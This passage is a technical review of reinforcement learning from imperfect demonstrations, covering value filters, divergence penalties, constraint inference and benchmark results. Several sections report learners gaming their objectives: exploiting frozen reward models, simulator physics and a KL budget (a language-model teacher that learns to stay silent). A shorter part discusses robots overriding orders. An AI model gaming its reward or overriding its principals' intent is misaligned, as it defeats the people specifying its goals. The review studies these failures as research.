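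Zhu and colleagues prove that if the critics' mean estimates converge to the true optimal values and their spread shrinks to zero, both versions of SPReD eventually give zero weight to any demonstrated action whose value under the best policy is lower than that of the best action. They present this as the reason a learner can surpass a poor demonstrator without a schedule. But "optimal" refers to the reward as written, so the proof also applies to the sideways step. Convergence is a strong assumption for a neural network, and in this example SPReD keeps protecting the glass only if that assumption fails.

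### Learners that scored well in the wrong way

Hester and colleagues report that learning programs typically find a scoring exploit in Road Runner that differs greatly from human play. Their human player's best episode scored 20,200. DQfD beat that score, stayed ahead of the program trained without demonstrations for 36 million steps and then matched it. This suggests that DQfD found the same exploit despite its margin loss, though Hester and colleagues don't say so. The exploit does little harm in a game where the score is the only aim, and the player may not have known about it.

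A clearer case comes from a simulated hand that opens a door. Dodeja and colleagues compared Q2RL, which chooses between a frozen imitator and a learner, with Warm-Start RL. Warm-Start RL had the higher success rate, but videos showed that its policy had moved away from the human demonstrations and exploited the simulator with movements that would not be feasible in the real world. Q2RL's hand grasped the handle first and then opened the door. The less usable policy scored higher because the success rate measures only whether the door opens. Dodeja and colleagues noticed the problem only by watching the videos, and they did not measure how often it occurred.

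Strange or unsafe movements can also come from a bad critic. On a real peg-insertion task, Dodeja and colleagues trained Cal-QL on successful demonstrations alone. The version that sampled its actions at random made jerky movements that no demonstration contained, and caused four safety violations during evaluation. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts, compared with 70% for the cloned policy. The low success rate suggests that the critic's value estimates were wrong even for the reward it was given. The door policy succeeded often, so its fault more likely came from what the reward and the simulator left out.

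Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied DQfD with a learned reward. An annotator compares pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learns to predict which clip the annotator will prefer:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the clips. In most runs the annotator was a program that compared the true game scores, so the researchers had a reliable standard to check against.

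They then froze the reward network from their most successful run and trained a new learner on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, this learner did much worse than one whose reward network kept learning from new comparisons. It found loopholes in the frozen reward, so the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Demonstrations are especially valuable in these three games, and every learner was trained with DQfD, so the margin loss evidently gave little protection. One likely reason is that this loss acts only in states the demonstrator visited, and a loophole can lie elsewhere.

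Even when the reward is complete, a learner's values can fail to reflect something the demonstrators know. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but can hardly win without cooperating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which players communicate only through their moves. An earlier program, DORA, had learned entirely by playing against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in a tournament with 62 people it averaged 13% of the points, slightly less than an equal share. Its values were suited to partners that played as it did, but human players have their own conventions. Starting from a policy cloned from human games didn't solve the problem, because the program drifted away from human play during training.

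### A permanent penalty for leaving the demonstrator

One response is to penalise the learner for as long as it trains whenever it departs from a policy π₀ cloned from the demonstrations:

maximise E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀)

As with advantage weights, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by an exponential, here exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result for language models, where the options are complete answers.

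For the arm, the options are complete routes. Suppose the cloned policy goes around the glass 99% of the time and straight through it 1% of the time. The straight route's return is 4.66 higher, which gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | Chance of taking the straight route |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.5% |

A strong penalty protects the glass, although the arm still hits it more often than it does under the cloned policy. The figures would be the same if there were no glass and the demonstrator had taken the longer route for no reason. Jing and colleagues objected to permanent penalties because such penalties change which policy is best. When the reward is incomplete, the designer wants that change, but the penalty also preserves every other habit of the demonstrator.

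Ibarz and colleagues saw this trade-off when they gradually removed DQfD's margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the human player was weak, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrations were essential.

The best evidence for a penalty comes from Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of a program called Diplodocus by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from a fixed imitation of human players. The table compares them with DORA and with BRBot, which learned to play well against imitated humans. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

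| Program | Average score against other programs | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Each program played 50 games against people. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the lead over BRBot in the last column is uncertain, though the lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

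The penalty works somewhat differently here than it would for the glass. Diplodocus models a population of players who stay close to human play to different degrees, but after the first turn it applies only a very weak penalty to its own moves. Much of the benefit probably comes from value estimates based on accurate predictions of human partners' moves. The result therefore shows that a penalty can keep value estimates realistic, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty can restrain a learner whose reward favours breaking a rule.

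### Why the penalty may not bind

The demonstrator's exact policy is unknown, so the penalty has to measure the distance from a cloned policy instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a learner can stay close to the cloned policy and still do things the demonstrator never would. Cloning is better at giving a high probability to what the demonstrator does than at ruling out what the demonstrator never does. Suppose the demonstrator never hits the glass but the cloned policy does so 1% of the time. A learner that also hits it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the cloned policy and infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

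The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program copies the demonstrator until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. No recording made before the event is evidence against this program. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the weight it gives to the program that only copies. A learner can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event for a total penalty of about 20 bits (14 nats, in natural logarithms), however long it then continues. More demonstrations hardly help, because it takes an extremely long time to run out of simple events that have never happened before.

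Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained it to write a teacher's lines in a chat, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. They limited the trained model's divergence from the original to 10 or 20 nats over a whole chat of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget early to establish the silence, after which the original model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. Even 10 nats, which produced a milder version of this behaviour, corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who behaves like this. Lengthening the chats without raising the budget did not make the empty replies less frequent.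 GPT-3.5 judged the original model's chats better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

The experiment used only a few training runs, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes. But the experiment does show how a learner can make an unlikely pattern permanent by taking a small one-time penalty. An unfamiliar arrangement of objects could give the robot arm a similar opportunity.

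A penalty on individual actions can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the cloned policy's sideways movement varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. Shifting each step by 0.5 cm adds a penalty of 0.125 nats, so eight steps bring the arm 4 cm closer to the glass for a total penalty of 1 nat. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who show that penalties on actions can be ineffective and propose penalising differences in the states a policy visits instead. Such a penalty would apply directly to the change in the arm's path.

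Kwa and colleagues prove that even such a penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a glitch gives a reward of 10,000 and the cloned policy triggers it once in a million attempts. A learner that triggers it once in a thousand attempts gains about 10 in average reward while diverging from the cloned policy by only 0.006 nats. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, and a bounded reward, like the arm's, rules out this failure.

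They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true performance can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. The errors in the glass example are not independent of true quality, because the straight route earns more reward by going through the glass.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the demonstrator. If three models give the straight route probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and the learner would incur an infinite penalty for taking it. The lowest probabilities can add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a penalty based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator's actual policy. Nobody yet knows how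 to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible first step but hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Inferring the missing constraint

A Q-filter treats the reward that a demonstrator gave up as evidence of a bad demonstration. Constraint inference treats it as evidence of a rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is known and look for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most likely. In a deterministic task, the probability of a permitted route under a set of constraints C is

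P(route | C) = exp(R(route)) / Σ exp(R(other))

where the sum runs over all the routes that C permits, including the chosen one. Forbidden routes have a probability of zero.

Suppose the demonstrator can only go around the glass or through it. With no constraint, the demonstrator would go around 0.9% of the time. If a constraint forbids the space the glass occupies, the demonstrator would always go around. A single recording of the demonstrator going around therefore favours the constraint by a factor of 107.

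Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Forbidding almost any place the demonstrators never visited makes their routes more likely, so the algorithm has to stop before the probability stops rising. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a term that keeps the set of constraints small.

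*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, builds on this approach. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such methods can give every state and action a feasibility score and multiply the scores along a route. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint to fit the demonstrations better. A learner could keep its ordinary critic but override the demonstrator only where the constraint permits the new action.

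The inferred constraint may not be the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover a larger set, which includes every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. If the demonstrator's arm needs 3 cm to stop, the forbidden zone extends beyond the glass on the side the arm approaches from. An arm that stops more quickly would stay farther from the glass than necessary.

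Demonstrations that never touch the glass also leave the exact boundary uncertain. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single constraint. A learner could use this distribution to reject any override with even a modest chance of violating a constraint.

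### Treating disagreement as evidence about the reward

Constraint inference assumes the written reward is correct apart from the missing rule. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations the designers have in mind. In one of their examples, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, without considering lava. Any penalty for lava is compatible with that choice, so a cautious robot that later encounters lava goes around it.

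If the arm's designer tested the reward only on an empty table, that reward is equally compatible with a penalty of 0 or 50 for breaking a glass. The demonstrator's detour is evidence that the penalty is larger than the 4.66 that the detour gives up. A learner that reasoned this way would raise its estimate of the penalty when its critic kept rating the learner's actions above the demonstrator's near the glass. A Q-filter would instead stop the learner from copying the demonstrator there.

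This works only if the learner can represent the glass as something that might matter. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied robots that infer a person's preferences from orders. When the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on inferred preferences can do better than one that obeys every order. But its performance suffers if its model omits a feature the person cares about. They suggest that a robot can look for signs of a missing feature in its own disobedience. Early on, it has little evidence against any order, so if it would already refuse one, its model is probably missing something. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience.

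A similar check could work for demonstrations. If the critic's errors are causing the overrides, the overrides should become less frequent or change location as its predictions improve. If the reward omits the glass, overrides should persist around the glass even when the predicted returns match the returns the arm collects. This pattern identifies which overrides a person should review, but it can't show that the demonstrator is right.

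Human review had a large effect in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. While the reward network kept learning, annotators saw clips of the learner's latest behaviour, so they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. The learner persistently exploited the reward only when the reward network was frozen. The researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward network directly, by automatically labelling demonstration clips as better than clips from the learner's first attempts. This improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It hurt performance in Breakout, because the human player had not used the game's best strategy and the reward network learned to assign higher reward to weaker play.

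Human feedback can also introduce new errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, a human annotator marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the learner sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

### Telling a constraint from a mistake

The main difficulty is that a constraint and a mistake can produce the same actions. A recording of the arm's detour doesn't show whether the person was protecting the glass or steering badly.

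Constraint inference resolves this ambiguity by assuming a level of skill for the demonstrator. The factor of 107 assumes that people choose routes in proportion to exp(R). If they choose in proportion to exp(0.2R), which makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much more common, an unconstrained demonstrator takes the detour 28% of the time and the factor falls to 3.5. A method that assumes too much skill will infer constraints from mistakes. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) reports that its method is robust to suboptimal demonstrations, but no method can distinguish a constraint from a mistake if both would produce the same data.

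Repetition helps if mistakes are independent. Even the less skilled demonstrator would take five detours in a row by chance only 0.2% of the time. *Shades of Success* (2026) explains that recordings of the same task rarely follow identical paths but consistently preserve what matters, and uses constraints learned from this consistency to assess how well a robot performs. But someone who always takes a detour out of habit is just as consistent, so five recordings of that habit reveal little more than one.

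The equipment may also cause a detour. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes noisy demonstrators from competent people whose controls limit them. For example, someone may have to switch a joystick between modes to move a robot arm in different directions. The best route available with those controls may be indirect, and a robot without that limitation need not copy it.

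Changing the circumstances can separate these explanations. The table shows what one would typically expect in each case.

| Reason for the detour | Same person, glass removed | Another person, glass present | Better controls, glass present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the glass | Goes straight | Goes around | Goes around |
| Isolated mistake | Usually goes straight | Usually goes straight | Usually goes straight |
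| Personal habit | Goes around | Usually goes straight | Goes around |
| Awkward controls | Goes around | Goes around | Goes straight |

The most informative way to test a repeated detour is to remove the glass. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates a related idea by choosing start and goal positions so that the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The paper tests this method in simulation and on a real robot arm, but the method relies on near-optimal demonstrations.

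*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) notes that one path may fit several kinds of physical constraint, such as a hinge or a slide. Force measurements can distinguish them, but experienced demonstrators may move so efficiently that they reveal little about contact. The paper's robot therefore makes exploratory movements of its own. This is reasonable for learning how a part moves, but a robot shouldn't test whether people object to an action, such as knocking over a glass, by doing it.

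When two robots handle an object together, the partner's reactions also provide information about the other robot's constraints. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) tested this on a task with two fixed arms. Using both robots' behaviour to infer one robot's constraints roughly halved the error compared with using the constrained robot's behaviour alone.

A recording sometimes shows which actions were mistakes. Qin and colleagues found it useful to mark the moments when people began to correct themselves. A sudden swerve followed by a correction suggests a slip, whereas a smooth curve that begins well before the glass suggests a deliberate choice. The simplest way to find out is to ask the demonstrator, who can often explain the detour or choose between videos of the two routes.

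If the learner can't ask anyone, it has to weigh the risk of copying a needless detour against the risk of dropping one that protected the glass. Copying a needless detour lowers the arm's return by 4.66. If breaking the glass is as bad as losing 50 in return, the detour is worth keeping whenever the chance that the demonstrator was protecting the glass exceeds about 9%. The critic can estimate the 4.66, but a person has to supply the 50 because the reward doesn't account for broken glass.

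## Benchmark results with imperfect demonstrations

Benchmarks for imperfect demonstrations usually assume the reward is complete, so value-based filtering is worthwhile if it finds enough of the demonstrator's mistakes to beat plain cloning. Its success depends heavily on what made the demonstrations imperfect.

### Where the imperfections come from

Many datasets combine recordings of different computer programs performing a task. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of fixed datasets for testing learners that can't collect new data, includes recordings of simulated walking robots controlled by partly trained programs. Some of its datasets mix expert and weaker recordings in equal parts. These mixtures can give the critic examples of different actions in similar states, along with their results.

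Other researchers add random actions to good demonstrations or mix random demonstrations with good ones. SPReD's test, for example, used 99 random demonstrations and one expert demonstration. Random actions often reduce reward soon afterwards, so the learner can reject them relatively easily.

Human demonstrators hesitate, miss a grasp and try again, or solve the same task in different ways. *D4RL* includes 25 human recordings for each of four tasks with a simulated hand. Fu and colleagues warn that human data can be narrow, and that people may act on information that the recorded state does not contain. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that because the data vary so little, the critic's targets often rely on values for actions missing from the data.

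For its "cloned" datasets, *D4RL* trains a policy on human recordings, runs it, and mixes the results half and half with the originals. According to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy supplies 2,500 attempts, and the 25 human recordings are repeated about 100 times each to match. The cloned policies don't complete the tasks, so a learner that does well on this data has mainly coped with a program's failures rather than with human mistakes.

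### People of different skill: robomimic

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a benchmark with machine-made and human data for simulated robot arms. The machine data came from programs saved during training. Most never succeeded, but the last few succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six people of varying skill recorded another 300. When moving a can to a bin, the two best of the six took 143 steps on average, and the two weakest took 304.

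The table shows success rates for several of the tasks. "Cloning with memory" uses a network that takes recent observations into account. BCQ and CQL are the methods for fixed data described earlier. IRIS uses learned values to choose short-term goals, then imitates the movements that reach them.

| Task | Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Machine | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% | 96% |
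| Move a can | Machine | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% | 48% |
| Move a can | One expert | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut | One expert | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% | 79% |
| Hang a tool | One expert | 29% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Move a can | Six people | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% | 93% |
| Fit a square nut | Six people | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% | 53% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | Six people | 11% | 65% | 3% | 0% | 11% |

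BCQ outperformed plain cloning on both machine-generated datasets but did worse on every human dataset in the table. BCQ chooses among actions that resemble the recorded ones, so it must have either chosen badly among plausible actions or modelled them less well than cloning did. On most of the human data, giving the policy memory helped far more than using learned values, probably because people's actions depend on what they have just done.

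In this benchmark, learned values didn't help most when some of the recordings were poor, although they should have. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the weakest pair's 100 nut-fitting recordings to the best pair's 100, BCQ's success rate fell from 32% to 15% and plain cloning's from 59% to 47%. Cloning with memory improved from 66% to 73%.

One likely reason is that the reward, given only for completing the task, contains little information about human mistakes. A clumsy demonstration that ends in success earns the same reward as a good one, only later, so the critic's value estimates for different actions are nearly equal, as they were with the Q-filter.

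That can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also struggled when the mistakes were obvious. For the Can-Paired dataset, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the bin and the other tossing it out of reach. A learner that ignored the tosses should succeed almost every time, but plain cloning scored 64%, cloning with memory 70%, BCQ 45%, CQL 6% and IRIS 75%.

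Even these scores are probably too high. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy at 40 points in training, with 50 attempts at each point, and reported the best result, averaged over three runs. If a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout, the best of 40 such tests would average about 65%, so cloning's 64% is what we would expect from a learner that copied the toss half the time. Choosing the policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings, or the last one saved, lowered success by 10% to 100% relative to the best result.

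### When learned values should beat cloning

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner uses recorded rewards but can't try anything out. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared worst-case guarantees for the two approaches. They assume a finite number of states and returns of at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible by no more than:

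Cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N

N is the number of records, |S| is the number of states, and H = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards matter. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour, as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the data. If the data come from the best policy, C is 1.

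With 100 states, a million records and H = 50, the formulas give 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline reinforcement learning when C = 1. When C = 1.02, they give 0.505 and 0.077. More data would not reduce the first term for cloning, because it would help the learner copy the demonstrator more accurately, including the flaws. These are upper limits, and either method may do much better in practice.

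When the data come from a perfect demonstrator, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than cloning unless the task has some helpful structure. Kumar and colleagues identify conditions that favour offline reinforcement learning:

- The task starts from different positions than the recordings did.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions work there. An arm can approach a block in many ways, for example, but must grasp it precisely. The reward can reveal which approaches are good enough, whereas cloning has to reproduce the demonstrator's.
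- The task is long, and the data are noisy but cover the states that the best policy visits. The guaranteed shortfall then grows with √H instead of H, so making a task 100 times longer multiplies it by 10 instead of 100.

The paper also considers cloning only the recordings with the highest returns. If the demonstrations are perfect, keeping a tenth of them makes the second term in cloning's guarantee ten times larger. Filtering helps only if it removes enough bad behaviour to make up for the lost data.

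The experiments compared behavioral cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), before and after tuning. The noisy data came from scripted programs that sometimes failed, and each noisy dataset was the same size as the expert dataset.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
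| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |
| Hammer a nail, human data | 71% | 63% | 78% | – |
| Open a door, human data | 86% | 70% | 79% | – |
| Spin a pen, human data | 73% | 64% | 74% | – |

Adding failures greatly improved CQL's results on the first three tasks, where the critic could learn from them what happens after a departure from the expert's path. On the human data, tuning made CQL competitive with cloning but not consistently better. The averages come from three runs, and Kumar and colleagues reported the best saved policy for cloning, which gave it an advantage.

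These results don't contradict robomimic's. Kumar and colleagues tested only program-generated noise, so their results don't show that CQL can exploit human mistakes. Their method for tuning CQL might have improved its very low robomimic scores, but not necessarily enough to match cloning with memory.

### Finding rare good actions

In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) tested how much bad data a value-based filter can handle. They trained programs on five simulated movement tasks, recorded them at intervals, and sorted the recordings into five levels by average score out of 1,000. To make a dataset noisier, they added recordings from weaker programs. In the noisiest dataset with expert data, steps from the two lowest levels outnumbered expert steps 65 to 1. Another dataset contained only recordings from the two lowest levels.

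The filter is close to CRR's binary rule, with the average over four sampled actions as its baseline. The table shows average scores over five runs on three of the tasks.

| Task | Data | Cloning | Filter | Filter with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Top two levels | 795 | 834 | 859 |
| Walker | 65 to 1 | 69 | 502 | 828 |
| Walker | Lowest two levels | 44 | 467 | 538 |
| Reacher | Top two levels | 134 | 451 | 137 |
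| Reacher | 65 to 1 | 17 | 947 | 961 |
| Reacher | Lowest two levels | 26 | 936 | 945 |
| Quadruped | Top two levels | 689 | 729 | 658 |
| Quadruped | 65 to 1 | 99 | 540 | 728 |
| Quadruped | Lowest two levels | 101 | 393 | 746 |

The filter handled the noise far better than cloning did. On the reaching task, it did better with no good recordings than with only good ones. Scores with only good recordings varied widely between runs, but the result fits the theory that a critic benefits from varied data.

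Noise hurt the filter mainly by leaving few actions for the actor to copy. The critics typically gave negative advantages to more than half of the records, and in some cases to 90%. At 90%, only about 51 records in a batch of 512 train the actor, so its updates become erratic. Many of the estimates were also so close to zero that their sign was a matter of chance. The share of accepted actions settled within the first few thousand updates, whereas Grigsby and Qi had expected the learner to copy most of the data at first and become more selective as the critic improved.

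The proposed fix, prioritised sampling, changes which records the actor trains on. The critic still trains on records drawn evenly from the dataset, and the advantage it estimates for each recorded action is stored. The actor then samples records in proportion to these stored advantages. An action usually has to receive a positive estimate twice before the actor copies it, which reduces the number accepted by chance. However, the actor will rarely train on a good action whose advantage the critic underestimates until the critic revises its estimate. Prioritised sampling also did worse than the plain filter on the good recordings for two of the three tasks in the table.

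The kind of noise mattered as well as the amount. In a simple task where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the filter coped with nine random actions for every expert one. But when the bad actions always turned the car around mid-climb, the learner copied them despite the filter. Grigsby and Qi suggest that so many similar records inflated the critic's value for the bad action. With prioritised sampling, the learner could solve the task, though its results varied a lot. People who share a bad habit would produce a similar concentration of mistakes, but none of these tests used human data.

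A binary filter was chosen because exponential weights were hard to tune. Nine exponential versions were tested on *D4RL* data. The version that scored highest on a walking task, with 4,509, scored only 26 on a hopping task, where another version reached 3,622.

### Putting demonstrations only in the buffer

A learner that can practise may not need a rule for copying. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which starts with an untrained policy, draws half of each batch from the recordings, and has no imitation loss. Zhu and colleagues later included RLPD among the methods they compared with SPReD.

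RLPD needs protection against inflated values for unfamiliar actions. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that no estimate can be larger than the overall size of the last layer's weights:

|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖

This limit prevents runaway values but still lets the learner try unfamiliar actions.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 tasks with ten runs each, and it matched or beat the best earlier method on each group of tasks. In one test with a simulated hand, they kept only the 22 expert human demonstrations from a set of 500 recordings. RLPD still outperformed earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. When there were many mediocre recordings, drawing half of each batch from them worked better than loading them all into the learner's own buffer, where they crowded out its newer experience.

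*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) shows when explicit imitation still helps. It builds on XQC, a recent actor-critic method. The simplest version that uses demonstrations simply adds them to the replay buffer. The full method also starts from a cloned policy, pre-trains the critic on the demonstrations, and penalises the learner for moving away from the cloned policy. The paper tests both versions on 11 simulated tasks, with ten runs each.

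The full method had its largest advantage where cloning already worked well. On robomimic's can task, the strongest competing versions needed about a million extra steps to match it. On two tasks where the cloned policy succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, using the buffer alone worked almost as well as the full method.

When Palenicek and colleagues replaced the penalty with an ordinary reward for exploring, the learner completely lost its cloned skill on six of the 11 tasks and never recovered. On the other five, the cloned policy was weak, so the learner had less skill to lose. All the demonstrations came from experts, so the experiment shows how to use a weak copy of a good demonstrator but doesn't test a bad one.

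### Filtering reversed recordings

*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing a critic's filter that screened robot-generated data, not human demonstrations of the task being learned. Pulling a rod out of a hole is easier than inserting it, so people demonstrated the removal, and the system played these recordings backwards to train an insertion policy. A robot then repeated the removal by itself, and the system reversed its successful attempts to produce a second set of insertion data, which the filter screened.

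The critic trains on the robot's attempts at insertion. It scores each step of a reversed recording by how much the estimated value rises, minus a small time penalty. The filter marks steps for removal if their smoothed scores fall in the lowest 30%. Unlike a Q-filter, it removes roughly the same share of the data even as the robot improves.

The policy trained in six rounds. In one test, Qiao and colleagues turned the critic's filter off for the first two rounds only.

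| Task | Round 2, with filter | Round 2, without | Round 6, with filter | Round 6, filter restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube | 95% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Move a cylinder | 65% | 65% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Insert a rod | 77.5% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack cubes | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |

Success on rod insertion dropped from 77.5% (31 of 40 attempts) to 50% (20 of 40), based on one training run of each version. Two more runs of the full method scored 80% and 70% in that round, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But the gap disappeared once the filter was back on, so early filtering sped up learning without improving the final result.

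Leaving the critic's filter off for all six rounds lowered average success on the four tasks from 96.3% to 44.4%. Removing a simpler filter, which uses no critic and only cuts or speeds up slow movements, lowered it to 28.1%, so some imperfections are easy to find without a value estimate.

### Baselines, runs and the benchmarks in 2026

A method's score can depend on who tunes it. RLPD's developers adjusted some of its settings for each group of tasks, and *SERL* (2024) uses it as the main algorithm in a set of robot-learning software. Palenicek and colleagues could not tune it to solve the robomimic tasks, and it also did poorly at block stacking in the SPReD tests. Results vary even for cloning, which barely worked on human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail in tests by Kostrikov and colleagues, whereas Kumar and colleagues reported success rates of 86% and 71%. The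 two groups used different measures, but differences in tuning may also explain part of the gap.

Nearly all the comparisons took place in simulation. Mandlekar and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot, but only with cloning. Qiao and colleagues tested their full method on four real tasks, where average success rose from 40% to 70%, but they tested removing the filter only in simulation.

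Researchers still use the older human datasets. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) trains on 900 robomimic recordings from the six operators, covering the cube, can and nut tasks. Cloning with memory already reached 100% on the cube and can tasks in 2021, so the nut task is more useful for comparing methods. Several newer tests, including those in *XQCfD* and BiGym 2.0, use only expert or successful demonstrations, so they don't show whether a learner can recognise a bad demonstration.

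### Counting wrongful overrides

Success rates don't measure how often a learner rejects good demonstrations. A learner whose filter discards hundreds of good grasps may still succeed 95% of the time if practice makes up for the loss, while a single filtering mistake at a critical state may cause another learner to fail every time. This also makes the mixed results of removing the Q-filter in the block-stacking experiments hard to interpret.

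A simulator could measure wrongful overrides directly, because it can return to a recorded state and try both actions. The test would have four steps:

1. Save the policy and critic at ten points in training, and draw 500 demonstrated states at random for each.
2. At each state, record whether the critic rates the demonstrated action or the learner's action higher.
3. Reset the simulator to that state, take the demonstrated action, and let the saved policy finish the episode. Then reset it again and do the same with the learner's action.
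4. Compare the two returns, and classify the state as a correct or wrongful imitation or override.

This test measures the share of good demonstrated actions that the critic would reject, the share of overrides that are wrongful, and the return lost with each wrongful override. The first measurement requires sampling from all demonstrated states, not just those with an override. With 50-step episodes, the test needs at most 500,000 simulated steps, half of what SPReD used to train on most of its tasks.

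If the policy and simulator are deterministic, one attempt with each of two actions is enough to compare them. Otherwise, detecting a small difference takes many attempts. Near a success rate of 50%, it takes about 800 attempts with each action before a difference of five percentage points is twice its standard error. Using the same random numbers for both actions can reduce this number, and so can comparing short sequences of actions, which usually differ more in value than single actions.

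The result also depends on how well the saved policy acts after the tested action. Repeating the test with the final policy choosing those later actions would show how many rejected actions became valuable once the learner had improved.

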